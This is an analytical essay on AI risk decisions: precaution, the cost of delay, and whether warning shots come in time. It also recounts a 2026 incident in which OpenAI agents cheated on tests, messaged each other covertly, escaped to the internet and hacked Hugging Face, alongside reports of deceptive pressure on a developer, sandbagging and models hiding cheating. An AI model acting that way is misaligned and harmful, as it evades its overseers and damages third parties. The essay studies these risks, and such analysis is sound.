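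The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, concludes that the leading companies' race to build ever more powerful AI is morally impermissible. He imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström lists three ways releasing a powerful new AI model differs from the jump: nobody knows the probability of disaster, the stakes are vastly greater, and the company has not asked the people it puts at risk. He thinks all three strengthen the obligation to hold back.

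The claim about stakes is doubtful. Scaling the taxi's four passengers up to the world's eight billion people multiplies the possible deaths by two billion. Multiplying the benefit by the same factor gives everyone on Earth five minutes, and a very useful AI model could plausibly give them more than that. The AI gamble may therefore be better per person than the taxi ride. Häggström's claim holds if the death of everyone is much worse than the same number of separate deaths, for instance because it also prevents all future generations. Many people believe this, but the taxi case does not establish it.

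His point about repetition is stronger. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of human extinction that a person would accept from continued AI development, and he put his own at 2 per cent. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model. If every release carries an independent risk p, the probability of at least one disaster in n releases is

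1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At 2 per cent, this passes one-half at the 35th release. The companies together could reach that number within a few years.

Repetition is also central to a 2014 paper on the precautionary principle by Nassim Taleb, a writer on risk, and his co-authors. They reserved the principle for ruin, meaning a loss from which there is no recovery, and for harm that can spread through a whole system. A gambler who keeps taking a small chance of ruin will eventually be ruined, however good the average bet looks, because a ruined player cannot keep playing to win the money back. They applied this reasoning to genetically modified crops but not to nuclear power on a small scale. Few plant scientists would agree about the crops, and the dispute shows a limit of the argument, which explains how to treat a risk of ruin but not how to establish that one exists.

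Both versions assume that the risk per round does not fall quickly. If it started at 2 per cent and halved with every release, the total over any number of releases would stay just under 4 per cent. Supporters of continued development can argue that developers learn from each model how to make the next one safer. Opponents can answer that the models are also becoming more capable, so the risk could equally rise.

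### When nobody can estimate the probability

All the formulas so far need a value for p. Under deep uncertainty, where nobody can give one that others have reason to accept, some philosophers recommend maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. If the worst result of building a system is human extinction and the worst result of restraint is slower growth, maximin requires restraint, however unlikely extinction may be.

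Always choosing the option with the least bad worst case would be absurd, since it would keep people from ever leaving the house. Stephen Gardiner, drawing on the political philosopher John Rawls, argued in 2006 that this rule makes sense only when reliable probabilities are missing, the rejected options have possible outcomes that nobody could accept, and the people deciding care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees. The feared outcome must also be realistic, so applying the rule still requires a rough judgement of probability.

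The condition that people care little about further gains is the hardest to meet for AI. A healthy person in a rich country may care little about becoming richer, but someone with an incurable disease may care a great deal about the medical advances that AI could bring. It is also unclear whether restraint has the better worst case. Without advanced AI, humanity might fail to stop an engineered pandemic. If both options could end in extinction, maximin gives no reason to prefer either.

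### Restraint carries risks too

Sunstein's main objection to a strong precautionary principle, made in *Laws of Fear* (2005), is that it forbids every option, including the precaution itself. Strict drug testing protects patients from side effects, but some patients die while they wait for the drug. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. Sunstein argued that people think the principle gives them guidance because they notice some risks and overlook others, usually the risks of doing nothing.

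AI offers plenty of examples. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, lists ways in which a pause could backfire:

- A pause that comes too early looks pointless, and people become less willing to accept one later.
- An exemption for national security moves the work into the military, where there is less openness.
- Chips and algorithms keep improving, so progress after the pause is more sudden and harder to manage.
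- Enforcement requires a powerful control apparatus, which pushes society in a totalitarian direction.
- A moratorium that was meant to be brief turns into a permanent ban.

The formula can account for all of these. Harm from restraint adds to C if the system is safe and reduces L, the net loss averted, if the system is dangerous. Either way, the threshold rises. Sunstein's objection therefore refutes any version of the principle that counts risks on only one side, but not the weak version.

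Sunstein kept a narrower rule, the Anti-Catastrophe Principle. Under this rule, regulators can reasonably act to eliminate the worst case when it would be catastrophic and nobody can assign it a probability. They must still weigh the costs, choose the cheapest effective measure and make sure that it does not create a catastrophic risk of its own. The rule can support some forms of restraint on AI, though Bostrom's list suggests that a heavily enforced worldwide ban might create such a risk.

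### Tiny probabilities and invented ones

If the possible loss is big enough, C/(C + L) comes so close to zero that almost any suspicion justifies a ban. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people alive means 8,000 expected deaths. Bostrom once conservatively estimated that 10¹⁶ people might live on Earth in the future, and counting them raises the figure to 10 billion. By that standard nobody should cross a street, because a chance encounter there could in principle lead to catastrophe, as chance encounters in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start the First World War.

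The same arithmetic can be used to argue against restraint, because there is some tiny chance that AI will save humanity from extinction by another cause. Philosophers compare such reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs everything else. Häggström gives the 8,000 deaths serious weight but does not let the calculation settle the question, and he prefers to leave future generations out of his case. He does not need to include them, because he thinks the risk of extinction from AI is in double-digit percentages. His argument for restraint therefore does not rely on tiny probabilities, though it does rely on that estimate.

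Critics say, with some justification, that such estimates are arbitrary. How much this matters depends on the measure's threshold. *AGI risk* gives a range of 0.1 to 90 per cent. If the threshold is 0.001 per cent, the whole range lies above it and a better estimate is unnecessary. If the threshold is 4.8 per cent, it falls within the range and the decision rests on guesswork. Weak estimates can therefore justify cheap measures, but they are a poor basis for expensive ones and an equally poor basis for confidence that a system is safe. The values of C and L are also guesses.

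### One release or all of them

Some philosophers and regulators avoid Pascal's wager by ignoring any risk below a fixed probability. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, identifies a difficulty with such cut-offs. She starts from the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive and accumulative risks. A decisive risk is the risk of one abrupt, enormous event. Vredenburgh's example is nuclear war, which a few people could start on purpose. An accumulative risk builds up as many AI systems weaken the institutions that rely on them, until a shock causes those institutions to collapse together. Vredenburgh compares this to a financial crisis, in which banks slowly lose resilience and no single bank causes the collapse.

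Limits on the most powerful systems could reduce a decisive risk, but would do less about the accumulative risk from thousands of ordinary systems running power grids, markets and government offices. For that risk, Vredenburgh recommends monitoring whole systems and testing their resilience, much as central banks test whether banks could survive a sudden shock. Even a technical ceiling on AI's capabilities would not remove the accumulative risk, because people could still deploy weaker systems too widely.

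Vredenburgh's main criticism is that the precautionary principle does not specify how many decisions to judge at once. Suppose it requires restraint above a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, and each release adds 0.05 per cent. Every release passes if regulators judge it alone, but 50 releases together carry a risk of about 2.5 per cent and fail. The principle therefore gives no stable answer. Vredenburgh thinks this will be common with accumulative risks and can also happen with decisive ones, where each slightly more advanced system adds a little to the total. She expects short-sighted politicians to judge each decision alone.

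This is a serious problem for any rule with a fixed trigger, but less so for the break-even formula, because a single release brings only part of the benefits as well as part of the risk. If holding back all 50 releases forgoes benefits of C = 1, holding back one forgoes about 0.02, and with L = 1,000 the threshold for a single release falls to 0.002 per cent. The risk of 0.05 per cent is well above that, so judging the releases one at a time leads to the same decision as judging them together. The formula works less well where accumulative risk has a tipping point. The first 49 systems might do no damage and the fiftieth might bring down the power grid, and nobody could say in advance what share of the loss to assign to each.

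### What delay costs

So far C has been a number without much content. The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, tried to work out how much risk AI-driven growth could be worth. In his simplest model, AI raises people's consumption by a rate g for each year that society uses it, and each year also brings a probability δ of human extinction. Society should continue as long as

δ × v ≤ g

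where v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000, judging by what people pay to reduce their risk of death, and yearly consumption is about $40,000 a head, so v is about 6. If AI produced growth of 10 per cent a year, far above the historical 2 per cent, the break-even risk would be 10/6, or about 1.7 per cent a year. That explains Jones's most striking result: at a risk of 2 per cent a year society should not use the AI at all, while at 1 per cent it should.

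How long society should keep using the AI depends on how much people gain from getting even richer. Under logarithmic utility, a common assumption in economics, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. Society should then use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If well-being instead approaches a ceiling as people get richer, society should stop much sooner. With a standard measure of risk aversion set at 2, it should stop after four and a half years, having become 57 per cent richer at a total extinction risk of 4 per cent. At a risk aversion of 3, the acceptable total risk is 2 per cent.

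Jones says the yearly risks of 1 and 2 per cent are "completely made up", and his model is more useful for showing which assumptions matter. It suggests that a higher income is a weak reason to risk extinction once people are fairly rich. It also implies that the poor have more reason than the rich to take that risk, because extra income does more for them. Houlden (2024) extended the model to include safety progress during a pause. In August 2025, he reported that a coding error had affected his results on pausing. In the corrected version, a pause is the best policy under some of his assumptions.

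However, Jones found that people might reasonably accept much larger risks if AI also lowers death rates, because its benefits and dangers would then both be measured in lives. Bostrom builds his argument on this. He compares developing AI to a dangerous operation that a patient with severe heart disease is considering, rather than to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by reversing ageing.

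In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, which is how long they would live if everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone, life expectancy rises as long as

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97 per cent. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added 20 years instead, the limit would be 33 per cent, and if it added one year, the limit would be about 2.4 per cent. Bostrom's more detailed models allow for safety research that lowers the risk over time. Many of them favour developing the technology quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, when researchers can study the actual system. He does not present this as a policy recommendation, since he considers only the interests of people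 alive today.

The deaths that superintelligence might have prevented are a stronger argument against long pauses than short ones. About 170,000 people die each day, which comes to 62 million a year, or roughly 0.8 per cent of the world's population. Even if superintelligence would have saved all of them, a year's delay would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points. For someone who puts that chance at 10 per cent, removing a tenth of the risk would be more than enough. Whether a year of extra safety research could achieve this is uncertain, but it is plausible. A 20-year pause would have to reduce the risk far more because the deaths add up each year, and further reductions would get harder as the easier safety problems were solved.

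In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, whose survival was central to Bostrom's earlier work, and assumes people want long lives far more than they seem to. He suspects that most people would think it mad to accept even a 1 per cent chance that AI kills everyone within a few years in exchange for a thousand years of life. He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent, since a patient decides on his own operation but whoever launches superintelligence decides for everybody. Häggström accepts that giving every person a veto would amount to a ban, and asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

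## Will a smaller incident give warning in time?

The main alternative to precaution is to let development continue, watch for trouble, and act once an incident shows the danger. This plan depends on a "warning shot", the usual term in the AI debate for a limited, recoverable harm that reveals a larger danger. Waiting avoids a lot of needless restraint if society can count on getting such a warning, but otherwise it means running the full risk of catastrophic harm and discovering the danger only afterwards.

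### The case for waiting

Dean Ball, the lead writer of the Trump White House's AI Action Plan, told the podcast host Wiblin in September 2025 that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive", responding to the people's impulses. Ball puts the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80 to 90 per cent and regards AI-assisted research on biological weapons as a real threat. But he worries that early rules are hard to undo. Lawmakers who act before they understand the technology might aim at rogue AI when the real problem is that a few companies have too much power. They might also regulate models by the computing power used to train them when they should be regulating companies. Faced with the Collingridge dilemma, he would rather act late on most questions than entrench a mistake.

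Policymakers can react to new AI capabilities before anyone is harmed. Ball opposed SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, in 2024 but supported its successor, SB 53, a year later. In between, he had been impressed by the ability of new "reasoning models", which work through a problem step by step before they answer. He also accepts small measures now, and concedes that markets and insurance deal badly with unlikely catastrophes.

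In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a system has to perform reliably in minor tasks before anyone trusts it with major ones, which gives a reason to expect warnings. Their example is a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it takes the order too literally, it may break traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners will shut it down and redesign it long before they let it make important decisions.

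Real use also exposes faults that testing misses. Epic, a company that makes software for hospitals, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors too many false alerts. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet spotted the disease. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that governments respond to failures. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced new curbs, such as circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too fast.

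In the meantime, both favour resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage from harms that nobody has predicted. Early warning systems, compulsory incident reports and legal protection for whistleblowers would help whether AI turns out to be ordinary or dangerous. On their website, AI as Normal Technology, they contrast resilience with "the false comfort of prediction". The weakness of this approach is that somebody has to pay for the preparation. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, discusses why governments have so far been reluctant to do so.

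AI systems that deliberately seek power might also give warning. If there were many such systems of uneven ability, the most overconfident would probably act first and fail, alerting everyone before a competent one tried. This is plausible if capabilities rise gradually and many developers are building such systems, but much less plausible if one system pulls far ahead.

### Why the warning might not come

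In the online companion to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI able to defeat humanity would not make a clumsy attempt first. A warning would have to come from a much weaker system, and people could easily draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist tricked an AI model into helping him make a biological weapon, for example, AI companies might respond that they must hurry to build better defences against pandemics, or that a smarter model would have seen through the trick.

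The two writers also doubt that warnings grow in proportion to the danger, since an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet. In *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?*, from If Anyone Builds It, they suggest that development could get out of control once AI can automate AI research, and that this might happen quietly inside a laboratory. They compare the brains of chimpanzees and humans, which are very similar apart from a fourfold difference in size. Nobody could have told from the brains alone at what point between the two a species becomes able to walk on the moon. The comparison shows that a threshold can be invisible, but it doesn't show whether AI has one.

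People may also take small warnings less seriously as they recur. When a model tries to escape only occasionally, and in a contrived laboratory test, people can explain it away. By the time a slightly more competent attempt occurs, they are used to hearing about such attempts.

Yudkowsky and Soares use COVID-19 as their main evidence that even a huge shock may change little. Researchers still dispute whether the pandemic began with a laboratory leak. Yudkowsky and Soares think the mere possibility should have been enough to end the riskiest gain-of-function research, which few scientists do and which has brought little benefit. Yet in August 2025 that research was continuing around the world, largely unrestricted. This is good evidence of how people respond to disputed warnings, but weaker evidence of how they would respond to a clear one. Governments can also react strongly but against the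 wrong target. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq, as some officials had already wanted to do. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a warning is useful mainly to people who have already prepared a response.

### What a useful warning needs

An incident protects people only if four things go right:

- Somebody notices it.
- Investigators trace it to its cause.
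- The people in charge understand what it implies about more capable systems.
- Enough time remains to act.

If each of the four steps has an 80 per cent chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, all four succeed only 41 per cent of the time.

Harm is much easier to trace to its cause with some technologies than with others. Narayanan and Kapoor note that when a vehicle fails, investigators can usually attribute the harm to the product, and the maker's reputation suffers at once. Researchers still disagree about which harms social media causes, and regulators have been slow to act. Some uses of AI will probably be like vehicles in this respect, and others like social media.

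Yudkowsky and Soares expect developers to have trouble tracing an AI incident to its cause. They contrast AI with Apollo 1, the spacecraft whose cabin caught fire during a launch rehearsal in January 1967, killing all three astronauts. NASA's engineers understood every component, so they could identify the probable cause: worn wiring near a leaky cooling line in a cabin full of pure oxygen. They changed their methods, and six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the moon succeeded. When an AI model misbehaves, according to Yudkowsky and Soares, its developers cannot find the specific fault responsible, so they retrain the model until the behaviour becomes rare.

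### What silence is worth

It is tempting to treat the absence of incidents as evidence of safety. It is evidence, but its strength depends on how likely a warning would have been. Let p be the probability that AI is dangerous, and let h be the probability that a real danger would have shown itself in a recognisable incident by now. If harmless AI would cause no such incident, the probability of danger after a period of silence is

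p(1 − h) / (1 − ph)

The numerator is the probability that the danger is real and has caused no incident. The denominator is the total probability of seeing no incident. If p is 10 per cent and h is 80 per cent, seeing no incident lowers the probability of danger to about 2 per cent. If h is only 20 per cent, it lowers the probability to about 8 per cent.

The break-even threshold determines whether this changes the decision. If a disaster would be 20 times as bad as needless restraint, the threshold is 4.8 per cent, and the absence of a warning favours going ahead if h is above 55 per cent. If a disaster would be 1,000 times as bad, h has to exceed 99 per cent. Few people could claim that much confidence in getting a warning, so for the worst harms its absence is rarely enough to justify going ahead.

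The value of h also depends on whether people recognise incidents when they happen. If a real danger would cause an incident 80 per cent of the time, but people would recognise only half of those incidents, h is 40 per cent, and the probability of danger falls only to about 6 per cent if no incident is recognised. An absence of incidents with weak systems is even weaker evidence of safety, as with the matches struck safely in air that holds too little methane to explode.

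### The climber and the chalk

Safety work can prevent the smaller incidents that would have served as warnings. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet off the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall, so it is better to refuse and let her break a few bones now.

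Cappelen and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI. Their first premise is that a safety failure on the scale of 10,000 deaths will happen sooner or later. They add that the failure will be worse the more powerful AI is when it happens, and that safety measures postpone it until AI is more powerful. If people shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse, then nobody should make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues offer this as a puzzle, and they challenge anyone who rejects the conclusion to say which premise is false.

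One reply is that people learn from failures, perhaps more from serious ones than from mild ones. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if giving the climber chalk is a mistake on one climb, it is a mistake on every later climb too. They also doubt that regulators and companies could learn quickly enough. They admit that they have no conclusive argument against someone who thinks one bad fall would end all climbing permanently, though they consider this view naive.

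The argument depends most on the premise that failure is certain, which is open to doubt. If safety work can prevent failure altogether, the argument fails. The premise that safety work postpones failure to a worse moment also fits some measures better than others. The philosophers themselves mention handles fixed to the rock, which help the climber up but also give her something to grab when she slips. Training a model until it stops misbehaving in tests may be like chalk, while being able to shut a model down quickly is more like a handle.

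Even so, training away small failures has a real drawback. Suppose developers remove most of them, so that h falls from 80 to 20 per cent while the underlying danger stays the same. Anyone who still interprets silence in the old way will put the probability of danger at 2 per cent when it is really 8. If the same work also halves the original danger, from 10 to 5 per cent, people are safer, but the correct figure after a period of silence is about 4 per cent, still twice what they would estimate.

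### The Hugging Face incident

Events at OpenAI in 2026 are the best test of this question so far. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in training runs that began in May found unintended ways to leave each other messages and to reach the internet. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some tasks may have had no solution. Agents that were stuck began to look for answers elsewhere and to work together. From 11 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained some private data.

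Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the models also hacked four other services, which it does not name. In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien call the attack the first publicly verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved organisation's systems from start to finish on their own.

OpenAI missed the early signs. In late May, about six weeks before the break-in, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related fault on 5 July did not understand what the messages meant. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* recounts that Hugging Face suspected an AI agent. OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own models until 20 July. Linch,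 in *Unreleased OpenAI Models Autonomously Hack HuggingFace*, thinks it was lucky that anyone discovered the incident. OpenAI now believes that its current monitoring software would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but it was not running such software on these tests.

The investigation went better than Yudkowsky and Soares might have predicted. OpenAI published a detailed account on 26 August, and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own. OpenAI found that agents had cheated to get higher scores, rarely gave up on impossible tasks, communicated without permission and adopted one another's goals. It also found that training had rewarded some earlier cheating, which "may have contributed" to the behaviour. This explanation is useful, though less exact than NASA's account of the Apollo fire.

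The discovery led other companies to disclose incidents of their own. Anthropic and Meta said their systems had gone rogue too, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*. In one case, reported second-hand in Newstex's *From simulation to reality*, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented human identities to press a software developer into accepting malicious code. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Some earlier incidents may therefore have gone unreported because nobody was looking for them.

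### The pauses that followed

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. When it published its account on 26 August, its largest planned run was still on hold. Other research, training and products continued, according to OpenAI's *Pacing our model development*. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) gives another reason for the pause, early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. It also describes significant costs and delays, and new monitoring that adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing power needed for the work it monitors.

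In September another research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI contained it and again paused training of its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. During the pause, OpenAI had its own agents attack its defences and repaired the flaws they found. On 22 October METR and Redwood reported further weaknesses from a review earlier in the year. OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

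The two pauses together lasted about 25 days. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote in August 2025 that humanity had met earlier warning signs with "a collective shrug". That description no longer fits, because OpenAI, a leading developer, twice stopped work that mattered to it. But the second pause came about a month after OpenAI announced the first, so the first round of repairs had left gaps. OpenAI also decided for itself when to stop and restart. In September it cited the August pause as an example of its commitment to slow or stop development when it cannot make a system safe enough.

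Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that OpenAI, after internal safety tests, had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the breach. The Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it was investigating the whole industry, although Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the incident. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slower pace, and six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House.

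In November EU leaders met in Dublin for their first summit devoted to AI, where the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton was due to brief them on its dangers. They came mostly to discuss catching up with the United States and China, according to Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026), a republished news report. Ball was right that governments react, but none of these reactions set a binding limit on what a company may train.

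### Two readings of the same incident

Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method behind modern chatbots, and he sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In November 2026 he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, speaking for himself, and opened by claiming that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and being so firmly in charge that no person could stop them, just as no private citizen could stop the US military. In the transcript from Christiano and Wiblin, he puts the chance at roughly 50% if people build AI as quickly and easily as they can. He hopes they will be more careful, and stresses that any such number is a personal opinion, because there is no model or set of similar events to derive it from.

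Christiano thinks the past few months have brought roughly what one would expect to see shortly before something very bad. In Wiblin's summary, the Hugging Face incident unfolded almost as an attempted takeover would, except mainly that the agents did not come to see humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. Christiano says in BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"* that such incidents have caused "very small-scale harms", but that the same behaviour in much more powerful systems might cause irreversible ones. He also doubts that anyone would react in time. Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as saying that risk assessment and governance are probably not mature enough to notice when things start to go wrong.

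He also sees a warning in an event that harmed nobody, a surge of new mathematics produced by AI systems in October 2026, which he believes surpassed the previous decade's progress. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) quotes him as saying that many people found this "an extremely alarming warning shot". He asked what would happen if research on AI itself sped up in the same way. What models could do had also changed Ball's mind about legislation before any of these incidents.

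Others see the July incident as a more ordinary failure. The security expert Alan Woodward told Scientific American that the agent was not really "running amok". The security company Bitdefender blames OpenAI for failing to isolate its test properly. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* makes a similar argument and criticizes inflated claims about recent security events. Some of OpenAI's findings support this reading. Giving a model the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT could reduce its tendency to attack infrastructure in the same test more than a hundredfold. Some agents also refused to join in.

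The two readings are partly compatible. Poor isolation explains how the agents got out, but not why many went on attacking Hugging Face after they had the answers they were looking for, which is the behaviour that worries Christiano.

How much a smaller incident should change anyone's estimate of the danger depends on how likely the incident would have been if AI were going to remain controllable. Suppose the incident had an 80 per cent chance of happening if AI is on a dangerous path, and a 40 per cent chance if AI is on a safe path but companies are careless. Someone who started with a 10 per cent probability of danger should raise it to about 18 per cent. If carelessness makes the incident equally likely on both paths, the probability should stay at 10 per cent.

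Later events may help show which reading is right. If the problem was isolation, better isolation should end such incidents, though the September escape counts somewhat against this. If Christiano is right, incidents may continue, but they may also stop for a bad reason, because models that developers penalise for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. A year with no observed incidents could mean that the repairs had worked or that the models had become better at hiding what they do.

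## How well can today's tests detect a dangerous AI system?

Developers test AI systems to try to find dangers before they cause incidents. The way to check how well a test detects something is to try it on cases where the answer is already known. For example, chemists can check how well people detect gas by smell by asking them to sniff mixtures of gas and air in known proportions. Nobody has a set of AI systems known to be capable of catastrophe, so nobody can count how many of them a test would catch. The likelihood ratio, which regulators need to decide how much weight to give a test result, is therefore mostly guesswork for AI.

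The main tests measure different things and can miss a danger for different reasons.

| Test | What it measures | How it can miss a danger | Who usually runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written exam | Whether a model knows what a dangerous expert knows | The model refuses or underperforms | Developers and research groups |
| Uplift trial | Whether people do better with a model than without it | There are too few participants, or they use the model badly | Developers and research groups |
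| Time horizon | How long a task a model can complete alone | The model cheats, or the tasks are too short | METR |
| Behavioural test | Whether a model misbehaves when it has the chance | The model recognises the test | Developers, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute |
| Reasoning monitor | Whether a model's written reasoning reveals misconduct | The model leaves out the evidence | Developers |

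### Testing for dangerous knowledge

Testers build a dangerous-capability evaluation by picking a harm, listing the steps needed to cause it, and writing tasks that stand in for those steps. They also need a comparison, because a model that only repeats what a search engine can find adds little danger. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an early example, which the company hoped could serve as a "tripwire". Fifty biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered questions about five stages of creating a biological threat. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The biologists used a special version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Graders scored the answers out of 10 without knowing which group they came from. GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for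 the students, but neither gain was statistically significant, so chance could plausibly explain both.

The study had 100 participants, so it could detect only very large effects. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025) reviewed it and three others in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* and concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk. They rightly point out that an attacker needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill as well as information. But small studies often miss moderate effects, so several of them without significant results are weak evidence of safety. The first study they reviewed had at most 12 participants and no internet-only group.

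Written exams give a more alarming picture. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about practical problems in laboratory work with viruses. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 model scored in the 95th percentile of expert virologists answering questions from their own specialities. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, three dozen experts averaged 22 per cent, while the latest models scored 55 to 61 per cent. An exam doesn't test anything a person has to do by hand, so it cannot support AI Frontiers' conclusion that such models increase biological risk by orders of magnitude.

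A test can also understate what a model could do. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices computer-based biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (the 95 per cent range was 2.63 to 6.87). The models often did better alone than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of them.

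Failing a task does not prove that a model lacks the ability, only that it failed with the instructions, tools and users in that test. A better prompt, extra software or more training might bring out an ability the model already had. The model might also have underperformed deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on its flagship model, states that Astra could do this without detection when testers told it to. Success is better evidence, provided the model did not cheat. Capability tests therefore establish only the minimum a model can do, while a regulator deciding whether to allow it wants to know the maximum.

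### A trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest randomised trial of its kind, which tested whether AI helps beginners with hands-on laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on techniques for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a stand-in, of a type common in gene therapy. All the participants could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters against dangerous requests switched off. Nobody showed either group how to do the experiments.

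The core sequence was to grow human cells, assemble DNA and produce the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed it (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without AI (6.6 per cent). AI seemed to help more with parts of the work. In the AI group 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3 per cent of the others, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI makes a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95 per cent range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a modest hindrance to a substantial help.

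The trial could not reliably detect an effect of AI because so few people finished in either group. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8 per cent to finish without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. They later calculated that the trial had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

Under the formula for weighing evidence, such a result should change anyone's mind only a little. Suppose that before the trial somebody thought AI was equally likely to double the odds or to have no effect. A test at the usual standard would find nothing significant about 64 per cent of the time if AI doubled the odds, and at least 95 per cent of the time if it had no effect. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 0.64/0.95, or 0.67, and the probability of a doubling falls only from 50 to about 40 per cent. The trial had a better chance of detecting a tripling, 73 per cent, so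 the same reasoning would lower the probability of a tripling from 50 to about 22 per cent.

These findings cover only models from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, since both the models and people's skill in using them are changing. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) examines the participants' conversations with the models and finds that the models often gave wrong advice, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. In the paper's example, a mid-2025 model recommends the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong method for joining them, while a 2026 model gets both right.

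Newer models could help the novices much more if bad advice held them back, but better advice would make less difference if the main obstacle was manual skill. Both groups in the trial found YouTube more helpful than any single model, which suggests that manual skill mattered. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, and a repeat would be slow. The original ended in August 2025 and its results appeared in February 2026, after developers had released newer models.

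### How long can a model work alone?

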